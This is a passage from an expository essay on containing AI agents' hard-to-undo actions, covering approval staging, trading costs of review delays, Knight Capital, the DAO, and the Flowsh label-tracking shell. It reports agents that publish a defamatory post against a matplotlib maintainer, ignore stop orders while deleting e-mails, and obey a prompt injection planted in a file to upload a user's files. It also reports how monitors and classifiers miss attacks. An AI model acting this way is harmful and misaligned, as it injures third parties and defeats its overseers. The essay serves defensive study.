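Courts face this problem whenever a jury hears inadmissible evidence. The judge can strike the evidence from the record and instruct the jurors to disregard it, but they have still heard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that the instruction does not eliminate the evidence's effect on verdicts. The analysis describes the remaining effect as small but "quite robust", as quoted in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to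 the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025).

Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) tested a package of four measures on mock jurors in a murder trial. The package made them suspicious of why the evidence had come up, gave them a substantive reason to ignore it, asked them to commit to ignoring it, and asked for their advice to future jurors. Conviction rates were significantly lower with the package than with the judge's instruction alone. A good correction from an agent's operator would likewise withdraw the claim and explain what went wrong.

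### Publication and the matplotlib post

The sender of an e-mail at least knows where to send a correction, but when an agent publishes something, its operator doesn't know who has read or copied it, or which readers will return to the page.

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires human involvement in new code and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and linked to it in the GitHub discussion.

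The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. In the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying that nobody had reviewed the post before it went out. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent was allowed to publish to the website.

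Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an agent. If the agent acted alone, a careful reviewer could have stopped the post while it waited in an outbox, and the agent could have continued coding in the meantime. Review by the operator would not have stopped the post if the operator wanted the attack.

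The agent soon published an apology but left the attack online. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", and notes that the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Some readers had already sided with the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw did so, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. This is his impression of online comments, so it doesn't measure how many readers believed the agent. Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked, did most of the work of compensating for its post. He spent hours that day writing a reply, and later said on The Shamblog, his website, that the reply had worked "for now".

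A second false publication followed when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised, but a copy survives in a web archive. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text with a specific explanation, because some readers took the brief withdrawal notice to mean that the original events were in doubt.

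He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain. Deletion can remove the evidence people need to judge the copies, such as the discussion where he explained why he closed the submission. If a false accusation has already spread, attaching a prominent correction to the original may do more good than deleting it.

Software packages spread even faster, because programs download them without anyone reading them. If an agent publishes a faulty package to a public registry, automated systems may install it within minutes. The operator can withdraw the package from the registry, but copies may remain on mirrors (servers that duplicate the registry), in companies' internal package stores and on every machine that has installed it.

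If the package contains an API key, the operator can revoke the key, which makes every copy useless at once because a key has value only while some service accepts it. No equivalent step exists if the package contains a customer's medical history.

### Approval requests are messages too

The usual safeguard is to ask a person for approval before sending a message. But the request for approval is also a message to a person, and the runtime has to send it before the task commits. The runtime can't put the request in the outbox, which holds messages until the task commits, because the task can't commit without the approval.

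Suppose the law firm's agent drafts an e-mail about its client's insolvency, and the runtime asks an IT administrator to approve it. The administrator refuses because the recipient's address is wrong. The e-mail is never sent, but the administrator now knows about the insolvency. No system that relies on human review can roll back what the reviewer has learned. Hiding the client's name would protect the client, but the reviewer might then be unable to tell whether the message was going to the right person. The firm should therefore choose reviewers who are already allowed to know the client's affairs.

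If the agent writes the approval request, its description of the action can also influence the reviewer's decision, and that description may contain errors or instructions planted by an attacker. A runtime can reduce this risk by showing the exact message and recipient from the outbox beside the agent's explanation.

A reviewer may approve too readily when requests pile up, or may not answer at all. After the complaints in December, the AI Village agents built a website where people could ask for help, and sent Binksmith a detailed request for approval. They checked for his answer all afternoon, but none came. MJ Rathbun's operator declined to review at all. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

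Even a clear instruction to wait for approval helps only if the runtime enforces it. Summer Yue, whom Willison quotes, told an agent to suggest which e-mails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's context and dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting messages and ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone, so she had to run to her computer to halt it. If the runtime had held the deletions until she approved them, the safeguard would not have depended on the instruction staying in the agent's context.

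## Trades, payments and other actions tied to a moment

Staging an order assumes that the reasons for it will still hold when someone releases it. If a reviewer takes five minutes to approve a share purchase, the price has moved in the meantime, and the purchase may no longer be a good one. The same delay doesn't change the message that the recipient of an e-mail gets.

### What a five-minute review costs

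Suppose an agent wants to buy $1 million of a share with an annual volatility of 40%, which means that the standard deviation of its yearly return is 40%. If price moves from one minute to the next are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. US exchanges are open for 390 minutes on about 252 days a year, or 98,280 minutes in all, so the standard deviation over five minutes is

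40% × √(5 / 98,280) ≈ 0.29%

That is about $2,850 on the order, or about $14,000 for a two-hour review. Even the 1.8 seconds that Yan's snapshot sandbox adds to a command corresponds to about $220. Yan considers that delay acceptable for coding but not for high-frequency trading.

These figures measure risk, not average loss. If the price is as likely to fall as to rise, an agent that buys five minutes late pays about the same on average as one that buys immediately, and someone who plans to keep the shares for ten years can ignore the difference. But if the agent is buying because of good news, other traders are buying too, and most of the rise may be over before the reviewer finishes.

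Delay also costs money when the agent already has an offer on the exchange. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes how news makes every such offer out of date at once, and the fastest traders take the stale ones. Suppose the agent has offered to sell $1 million of shares at a fixed price and now wants to withdraw the offer. If the withdrawal has to wait for a five-minute review, other traders can buy at the old price if the share has risen and do nothing if it has fallen. Under the assumptions above, this choice is worth on average

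$2,850 / √(2π) ≈ $1,140

to them, at the expense of the agent's user. Holding every trading action for review therefore makes some of them riskier, because cancelling an offer is an action too.

### When the facts change before the commit

A staged action also depends on what the agent read before requesting it. Suppose a user sets a limit of $600 for a flight. The agent finds a $500 fare at three o'clock and stages the purchase, but when the runtime commits the purchase at five, the fare is $700, which is over the limit. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It also occurs in operating systems, when a program checks that a file is safe and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

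Agents have this problem even without staging, because the model takes several seconds to choose each step. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents. On one test page, a ticket price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent, told to buy at $600 or less, is still deciding. On others, an item sells out or a one-time password expires. All ten agents failed these tests. Three agents that identify buttons by their place in the page's code, rather than their position on the screen, avoided clicking on advertisements that had moved into the way, but they did no better on prices.

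The researchers then added software to one agent that records changes to the page while the model is thinking and cancels the action if it finds any. Failures fell from all 14 test cases to none, with each case run ten times. Adding a warning about page changes to the model's prompt made no difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the last check and the click, compared with around ten seconds of thinking.

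The result measures wrong actions avoided, not tasks completed. The software can stop the agent for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, and it can't make an expired password valid again. Because it monitors only the page, it would miss a fare change that had reached the airline's database but not yet the screen.

The same gap exists between separate tool calls. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, the agent had to rely on something it had checked earlier that could have changed since. Merging the check and the action into one tool call reduced the average time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Combining this with two other defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%.

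That 12% is hard to reconcile with 56 tasks out of 66, which is 85%. The count probably came from the paper's automatic detector, which recognised only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. 14% of the 55 vulnerable plans is about 8 tasks out of 66, or 12%. If so, most vulnerable runs went uncounted both before and after the defences, and the improvement is weak evidence about the total. Research on the problem is also scarce. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists only these two papers in its category for the problem.

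Staging can stretch the gap between reading a fact and acting on it from seconds to hours. A runtime can shorten it again by re-validation, in which it records the facts the agent relied on and rereads them just before the commit. This is reliable in a database, which can check and update its records in one step, but an airline fare may still change between the second reading and the purchase.

A more reliable method is to attach the condition to the action and have the system that controls the relevant facts check it. A limit order, for example, instructs an exchange to buy only at a stated price or better. The exchange checks the price as it makes the trade, so the price can't change between the check and the trade. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar method for browsers, in which the agent would submit a click with a description of the page it expects, and the browser would refuse the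 click if the page had changed.

A condition protects only against the events it covers. A limit order to buy shares at up to $50 will still go through at $45 after the company has admitted fraud, even though the user may no longer want the shares at any price. The agent also has to set its conditions in advance, so it can't reconsider if something unexpected happens.

### Asking for a price can move it

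Checking a price again is harmless on a stock exchange that publishes the same prices to every subscriber. But most corporate bonds and many other assets trade directly between a customer and a dealer. The customer has to ask for a price, often by sending a request for quote to several dealers at once. The runtime can't stage this request, and each dealer who receives it learns that someone may want to trade.

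Suppose an agent wants to buy $10 million of a rarely traded bond and asks four dealers for quotes. The dealer that wins the trade may have to find bonds to deliver. The other three know about the large purchase, and one of them could buy bonds first and sell them to the winner at a higher price. A dealer that expects this will quote the agent a higher price from the start.

Baldauf and Mollner (2024), in *Competition and Information Leakage*, analyse this trade-off in a mathematical model. Contacting another dealer increases competition and may find someone who already wants to sell, but it also gives more information to dealers who might trade ahead of the client. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that dealers' profit margins cost the client $12,000 divided by the number of dealers, n, and that each losing dealer adds $1,500 through leakage:

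cost(n) = 12,000 / n + 1,500 × (n − 1)

The cost is $12,000 when asking one dealer, $7,500 with two, $7,000 with three and $7,500 again with four. An agent that seeks the best price by asking every dealer would therefore do worse than one that asks three. In Baldauf and Mollner's model, the client also does best by hiding whether it wants to buy or sell, which it can do by asking each dealer for both a buying and a selling price.

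A request for a quote can affect prices even if no trade follows. *Liquidity Dynamics in RFQ Markets and Impact on Pricing* (2023) treats the direction of incoming requests as a sign of clients' sentiment and assumes that the price drifts with the imbalance between buy and sell requests. The assumption concerns the overall flow of requests, so it doesn't show how far a single request moves a price.

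Asking a dealer for a price twice can reveal more than asking once. Aldridge cites a 2012 analysis by Zhu in which dealers offer a seller worse prices if they infer that other dealers have turned the seller down. An agent restored by a rollback could cause this by accident if it asks the same dealers again, because they may conclude that it failed to find a better price elsewhere.

Disclosure doesn't always lead to a worse price, however. Pinter, Wang and Zou find that dealers offer well-informed clients better prices to attract their orders, which help the dealers set later quotes. An agent making a single trade might therefore benefit from appearing informed. An agent buying a large amount in instalments might get a good price on the first but worse prices on the rest, as dealers adjust their quotes.

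### Final does not mean irreversible

People often call a payment irreversible when they mean it is final. A transaction is final when the system's rules no longer let anyone cancel it. The duplicate $500 payment to Bob, in the earlier example, may be final as soon as the bank completes it, but Bob can still send the money back. Conversely, an exchange may cancel a trade after other investors have acted on its price. The trade was not final, but cancelling it doesn't fully restore the earlier state.

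Exchanges cancel mistaken trades only in narrow circumstances. The US exchange NYSE Arca's *Rule 7.10-E. Clearly Erroneous Executions*, as filed in 2022, gives a trader 30 minutes to request a review. A trade in the main session qualifies only if its price differs from a reference price, usually that of the last trade, by at least 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% above that. The rule's definition of an error includes a wrong number of shares, but these tests concern only the price. An agent that buys 10,000 shares instead of 100 at the market price therefore normally can't cancel the trade unless the seller agrees.

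Most trades in normal hours don't qualify for review. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the equivalent rule for trades made off the exchanges, likewise limits reviews in normal hours to a few exceptions, such as trades made when the market's price bands were unavailable. These bands are meant to prevent trades too far from recent prices, and they have largely replaced cancelling such trades afterwards. A runtime that validates everything at the end of a two-hour task would often miss even the 30-minute window.

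#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, made far more trades than it intended. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, reconstructed the error in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In about 45 minutes, the old code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales.

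IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market* reports that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight wanted more trades cancelled, but the SEC held to its rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012). Knight instead had to sell the shares it had bought by accident. Popper (2012), in the New York Times, put the loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million.

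These sales didn't undo the effects of the original trades. In 37 stocks, the price had moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of all trades. Some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, and some got worse. Cancelling all the trades would have shifted part of Knight's loss to people who had bought from it in good faith and might already have resold. SEC chair Mary Schapiro defended the outcome in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), saying that clear rules on which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty.

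The case also shows the limits of conditional orders. Knight had a control that required an order's price to be within 9.5% of the market price. It didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, and it wouldn't have stopped mistaken orders at ordinary prices anyway. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it. That comparison would have shown that a few hundred orders had become millions.

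#### The DAO

No official can cancel a transfer on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Aldridge notes that blockchains differ in how soon a transfer becomes final. A Bitcoin transfer becomes less likely to change over time but is never fully final, while Ethereum currently finalizes transfers after about 15 minutes.

The best-known reversal took place on Ethereum in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the blockchain. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. The program accepted the transfers as valid, but its rules kept the stolen ether locked for about four weeks. After a debate among Ethereum's users, most of the network adopted new software in July that moved the ether to an account from which the fund's investors could withdraw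 it. A minority refused and continued the original blockchain, without reversing the theft, under the name Ethereum Classic.

The network therefore reversed a theft that was final under its own rules. This restored the investors' money, but it split the network and required thousands of people to agree to an exception. Someone whose agent sends $500 to the wrong address can't expect the same treatment, so the transfer is irreversible unless the recipient returns it.

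### Holds, reservations and settlement delays

Some businesses make actions stageable by agreeing to wait. The hotel in the earlier visa example, for instance, issues a real confirmation number before the guest has finally decided to travel. But waiting always costs someone something:

| Arrangement | What happens | Who bears the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation | The customer's bank sets money aside, and the merchant collects ("captures") it later or releases it | The customer, who can't spend the money; the merchant, if the authorisation expires first |
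| Refundable reservation | The hotel keeps a room, and the guest can cancel until a deadline | The hotel, which may have an empty room, or guests who pay more for a refundable rate |
| Escrow | A third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers | The buyer and the seller, who both go without the money and share or negotiate the fee |
| Settlement delay | A trade binds both sides at once, but shares and money change hands later | Both sides, since either could default before then |

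A runtime can use these arrangements only as far as the other party allows. With a card payment, for example, the merchant decides when to capture the money. If the merchant captures it as soon as the customer orders, the agent's runtime can't delay the capture until its own commit, and has to ask for a refund if the task fails.

US shares settle one business day after a trade, but the price is fixed at the moment of the trade, so the delay doesn't stage the price. It does leave some time to correct mistakes. For instance, FINRA can cancel a series of trades based on badly wrong information about a security, but only before they reach their settlement date. Some systems built on Ethereum make even honest users wait about seven days to withdraw funds, so that others can challenge a fraudulent transaction.

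Exchanges can also make all traders wait together. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then carries them out at a single price, so nobody gains by being a fraction of a second faster. But no new price can form between auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange shortened its interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, then switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge cites research that found better liquidity and more accurate prices for small and medium-sized companies after the switch, although individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. If waits of a few seconds measurably worsen trading, exchanges are unlikely to allow a five-minute review.

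Free holds are easiest to find where a delay does little damage. They are common for hotel rooms and rare for shares, and the earlier calculation helps explain why. The right to buy $1 million of a volatile share at a fixed price for five minutes is worth about $1,140, so a dealer has little reason to give it away. A hotel's room rate rarely changes much in five minutes, and the hotel can probably still sell the room if the guest cancels.

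Agents could make free cancellation harder to find. A runtime that explores eight itineraries in parallel might reserve eight hotel rooms and cancel seven. Its user pays nothing for the cancelled rooms, but the hotels may have turned away other guests. If many agents did this, hotels would have good reason to demand deposits or shorten their cancellation periods.

### Physical acts

No business arrangement can restore material that has been used up. Suppose an agent controls a laboratory robot and has 200 microlitres of a patient's blood, enough for four tests. Restoring the agent's files after a failed test doesn't bring back the blood the test used. The patient may be able to give more, but new blood can't replace a sample taken before a treatment that has since begun.

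The agent can rehearse the procedure in a simulation, which may reveal that the robot's arm would hit a rack or that two steps are in the wrong order. A test run with coloured water can catch further mistakes, such as a badly calibrated pump. But a clot in the real blood may still block the equipment, and a simulation can't produce the test result, because that depends on what is in this patient's blood. If the agent needs the result to choose the next test, it has to use up some of the sample.

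Timing also limits human review when an agent runs lab tests with a robot. Some chemical reactions have to be stopped after a set number of minutes, so pausing halfway for approval would ruin the sample. The reviewer has to approve the whole timed sequence before it starts, including what the robot should do if a step fails. If a blood sample is divided into four equal portions, the agent can test one and keep the other three frozen until someone has checked the result, so a mistake would waste only a quarter of the blood.

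## What can be done with actions that cannot be staged

How much effort these actions deserve depends partly on how often agents take them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible. That figure doesn't show how many of the calls could have waited, or whether any of them were reads.

### What the 0.8% figure counts

The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude classified each call using the surrounding instructions and conversation, and labeled about 8,000 of them (0.8%) irreversible. The article gives only one example, sending an e-mail to a customer, and doesn't say whether a web search could count.

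An e-mail to a customer can often wait in an outbox, so the figure probably includes many actions that a runtime can stage. It may also leave out searches that a runtime can't stage. Anthropic couldn't link calls into longer tasks, so its method is poorly suited to finding facts that leak over several searches. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small file edits. An agent that writes to customers all day would have a much higher rate. Even at 0.8%, an agent takes one irreversible action every 125 calls on average. The 0.8% figure is good evidence that most of what agents do is easy to undo, but it is little help in estimating how often they disclose something by reading.

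The irreversible share is much larger when counting tools instead of calls. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rated 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, with 21.5% in its irreversible class and 62.1% in a class with no effect on the outside world. These are draft ratings, and they don't reflect how often agents use each tool. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

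How reads are treated matters because agents read so much. In *SREGym* (2026), a test in which agents diagnose faults in cloud systems, about 60% to 72% of tool calls were read-only inspections. Most of these disclosed nothing outside the operator's own systems. But if 60% of an agent's calls were reads, and one read in twenty sent something confidential to an outside party, those reads alone would make up 3% of all calls, nearly four times Anthropic's figure.

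When an action can't be staged, a runtime can check it before release, answer it from a stored copy, simulate the outside party, limit the information available to the agent, or ask a person. Some businesses also offer the holds and escrow described earlier.

### Checking a request before it leaves

The simplest check is a list of permitted websites, but permission to contact a site includes permission to use everything the site offers. Anthropic learned this with Claude Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic fixed this by checking that each request carries the credentials issued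 to that user's session.

A check can also depend on what the agent has already read. Once the agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval of any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 attacks, while a rule covering only writes would have done so in 18. The other 11 were covered only because the rule treats a web fetch as a possible disclosure.

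The extra protection raised the number of approval requests in harmless runs only slightly, from 1,895 to 1,904. But even treating every web visit as irreversible raised it only to 1,911, which suggests that these runs rarely used the web. A research agent would probably trigger far more requests. The recordings also came from a single older model, and nobody tested what the agents would have done after a refusal.

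A model, rather than a fixed rule, can decide whether to allow an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows file reads automatically but sends web fetches and shell commands to such a model, called a classifier. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

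The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. This prevents hostile text in a web page from influencing it directly, but it also means the classifier can't determine whether a name in a search came from a public article or a confidential file.

### How Flowsh labels data

Flowsh is a label-tracking command shell that Kim and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, described in November 2026. It stages file changes in a private layer and checks them after each command ends, but it checks every network request, including GET requests, before sending it.

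Each information-flow label has two parts. One records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Public data has everyone on its list. When a command uses data from several sources, Flowsh combines their labels with a join rule:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i₁ and i₂ are the trust levels of the two sources, and the result is untrusted if either source is. R₁ and R₂ are their sets of permitted readers, and only people in both sets may read the result. For example, if the user and the research team may read one file, and the user and the sales team may read another, only the user may read a summary of both.

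In the tested policy, Flowsh allows a request to destination d if

i = trusted ∨ d ∈ R

so either everything that influenced the command was trusted, or the destination may read the data. Trusted commands can change any file. Untrusted ones can change files only in the project and temporary folders, and even there they can't change certain protected files.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find related work on the web and compare it with a confidential design. One of the papers contains instructions to install a program that would send the design to an attacker:

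| Step | Label after the step | What Flowsh does |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the task | Trusted, public | – |
| The agent downloads the paper | Untrusted, public | Allows the request, since the agent has read nothing confidential |
| The agent reads the design | Untrusted, for the user and research team only | Allows the read and updates the label |
| The agent saves its comparison in the project folder | Unchanged | Stages the file, then applies the change automatically |
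| The planted instructions try to install the program and upload the design | Unchanged | Blocks the network requests and asks for approval of any changes outside the project |

The user approves or rejects all of a command's file changes together, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent. When a request is blocked, however, the command receives an error and continues without the response. The agent can then ask for permission to contact that destination in its next command, and Flowsh asks the user whether to grant it.

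Once the agent has read both the paper and the design, Flowsh blocks even a visit to a harmless public page, because which page the agent chooses could reveal something. OpenAI's public-address check doesn't prevent that kind of leak. But Flowsh also blocks searches that have nothing to do with the design, because it tracks what a command has read and doesn't check whether that data influenced the request.

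The order of the steps also matters. If the agent reads the design before it has seen anything untrusted, its first web search goes through, even if the search describes the design. The policy allows this because it is meant to stop attackers from causing disclosures, and no attacker could have influenced the agent by then. A law firm's agent that had read only trusted files could therefore search for a client's name together with "insolvency". Kim and colleagues note that an operator can remove this exception, but the agent would then request approval more often. The stricter setting would be the relevant one for the leaks that Gurung and colleagues measured in research agents, which happened without an attacker.

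### How well Flowsh worked

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings from e-mails and comparing papers with a private project, running each task three times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. They also built 19 attacks and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once it has read the planted text.

| Defence | Runs completed, with approvals | Approval requests per completed task | Runs completed, without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
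|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

The strict sandbox allowed no file changes and let shell commands contact only sites that distribute software packages. The permissive sandbox allowed everything, but in the setting with approvals the researchers had it ask before every shell command, so it made 6.7 requests per task. Flowsh completed nearly as many runs with less than a fifth of the requests. On Terminal-Bench, a standard set of command-line tasks, it made 0.4 requests per completed task and completed 67.8% of runs, compared with 9.7 requests and 77.5%.

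When no one could approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data, but only 6 of the 27 (22.2%) that mixed untrusted and confidential data. With approvals, it completed 21 of those 27. A research agent that compares web pages with private files mixes data this way, so 22.2% is a better guide to how often it would succeed without approvals than the overall 58.8%.

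Fifteen of the 18 trusted runs involved confidential data, yet Flowsh made no approval requests in any of them. The exception for trusted data is probably part of the reason, and a stricter policy might not do as well. The researchers labelled the task files themselves. A company would have to decide who may read each of its files, and a wrong label would let data out without warning.

Flowsh slows agents down moderately. A shell command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer. Flowsh also ends every program when the command that started it finishes, so agents can't keep a server running in the background. This caused 21 of Flowsh's 86 failures on Terminal-Bench.

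### Stored copies and simulated services

An agent that reads from a stored copy doesn't have to send a request. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent for research groups that searches a local collection of documents as well as the web. With the model Qwen3.8, more than half of the improvement from the agent software remained when a filter blocked every outgoing request. With gpt-oss-20b, the agent searched the web for only 17 of 199 questions.

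Making a copy for a particular task can still reveal something. Downloading every article on insolvency the day before a board meeting, for example, could reveal a good deal. Copies also go out of date, which hardly matters for a textbook but makes them useless for air fares.

The software in *MuninAI* logged each request it blocked, which suggests a way to review searches as a group. An agent could first work offline and list the searches it still needs. A reviewer could then check what the searches would reveal in combination, before the agent sends any of them. This works for only one round at a time, since the agent's next searches may depend on the results.

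An operator can simulate the outside party instead of the data. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh against imitation e-mail, calendar and code-hosting services that accept the same requests as the real ones. With such services, an operator can check whether an agent would book the wrong date or send a file to the wrong person. Anthropic similarly recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first.

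A simulation can return only what its builder put in or what a model invents, so an agent still has to contact the real party when it needs a fact only that party knows.

### Limiting what the agent knows

An agent can't disclose something it never learned. Microsoft applies this principle to passwords and keys in Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in customers' cloud systems. The agent's programs receive a placeholder instead of a real key. When a program sends a request, software outside the agent's sandbox replaces the placeholder with a short-lived key. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination, so a stolen one is of little use.

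Microsoft adopted these controls after several mishaps that involved no attacker. In one test, the agent had to read a screenshot but had no tool for interpreting images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. The agent was only trying to read, but it gave the image to a company that nobody had vetted. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default.

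In another case, the agent found a customer's password in some code, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. By the time the agent wrote the note, the password was already in several places. Microsoft is piloting software that removes recognised secrets from a tool's output before the model sees them. This suits passwords, which often have a recognisable form, but it is much harder to recognise that a sentence about a client's loans is confidential.

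An agent can also keep confidential facts out of its requests by doing general research before it reads them. The law firm's agent could finish its research on insolvency before opening the client's file, which would also avoid approval requests under Flowsh's policy. Alternatively, one agent could search the web without access to the file, and another could apply the results to the client without access to the web. Neither approach works when the file determines what to search for, as in the *MosaicLeaks* tasks, where an agent needs a private figure to form its next question.

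### Asking a person

Human approval may be less safe than it looks, because people approve almost everything. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code, but most requests are probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer rate of 97% and describes a more direct test of users' attention. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

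The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Willison points out that the classifier still let 11% through. Adding the testers as a second check would barely have helped, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

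Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or classifiers would detect a client's name in an ordinary-looking search.

These findings matter for Flowsh because Kim and colleagues assumed a perfect reviewer, who rejected every action influenced by an attack and approved everything else. Under that assumption, even the permissive sandbox stopped every attack. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so a real reviewer would not yet be tired of prompts. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, so fewer prompts won't be enough.

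Flowsh can also show the reviewer which files would change and where confidential data would go. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether this improves decisions. The form of the question may matter, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

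A plan could at least state which sites the agent will contact and what information it may send them. The law firm could approve searches about insolvency procedure that don't name the client, and the runtime could then enforce that limit without requiring approval for each search.

In its February study, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well for file edits, which the user can reverse. If the agent has already revealed confidential information in a search, interrupting can prevent further searches but can't undo the disclosure.

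### When a check fails

If a harmful action gets through, the operator has to repair what they can, and few research systems help with that. Among 435 works, *Always-On Agents* found 27 with rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. Those 27 include different kinds of rollback, and ways to undo effects outside the agent are even rarer. The count covers published research, not commercial products, so it doesn't show what share of agents in use can recover from mistakes.

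Restoring an earlier state can also cause new damage if the operator discovers the mistake late. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the original file. This erased the second writer's work in all four tests. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved that work. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

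A confidential search cannot be repaired this way, but the operator can still limit the harm if it has a record of what the agent sent and to whom. *Always-On Agents* proposes linking each action to the stored information that led to it, so that an operator who finds a bad record can trace the decisions it affected. The law firm could check a log of outgoing requests to see whether the search company received the client's name, which the firm needs to know before it can warn the client.

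## Can containment by transactions be complete?

A log of what leaked matters only if containment can fail, and some designs aim for complete containment. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task commits if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them so that "no invalid side effects remain".

The argument that transactions can achieve this is simple. If the runtime intercepts every effect, knows what kind of effect it is, holds it until the final check and silently discards it when the check fails, then a failed task changes nothing outside. This depends on five premises:

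1. Every channel from the agent to the outside passes through the runtime.
2. The runtime can classify each effect before it happens.
3. The agent can finish its task while the effects wait.
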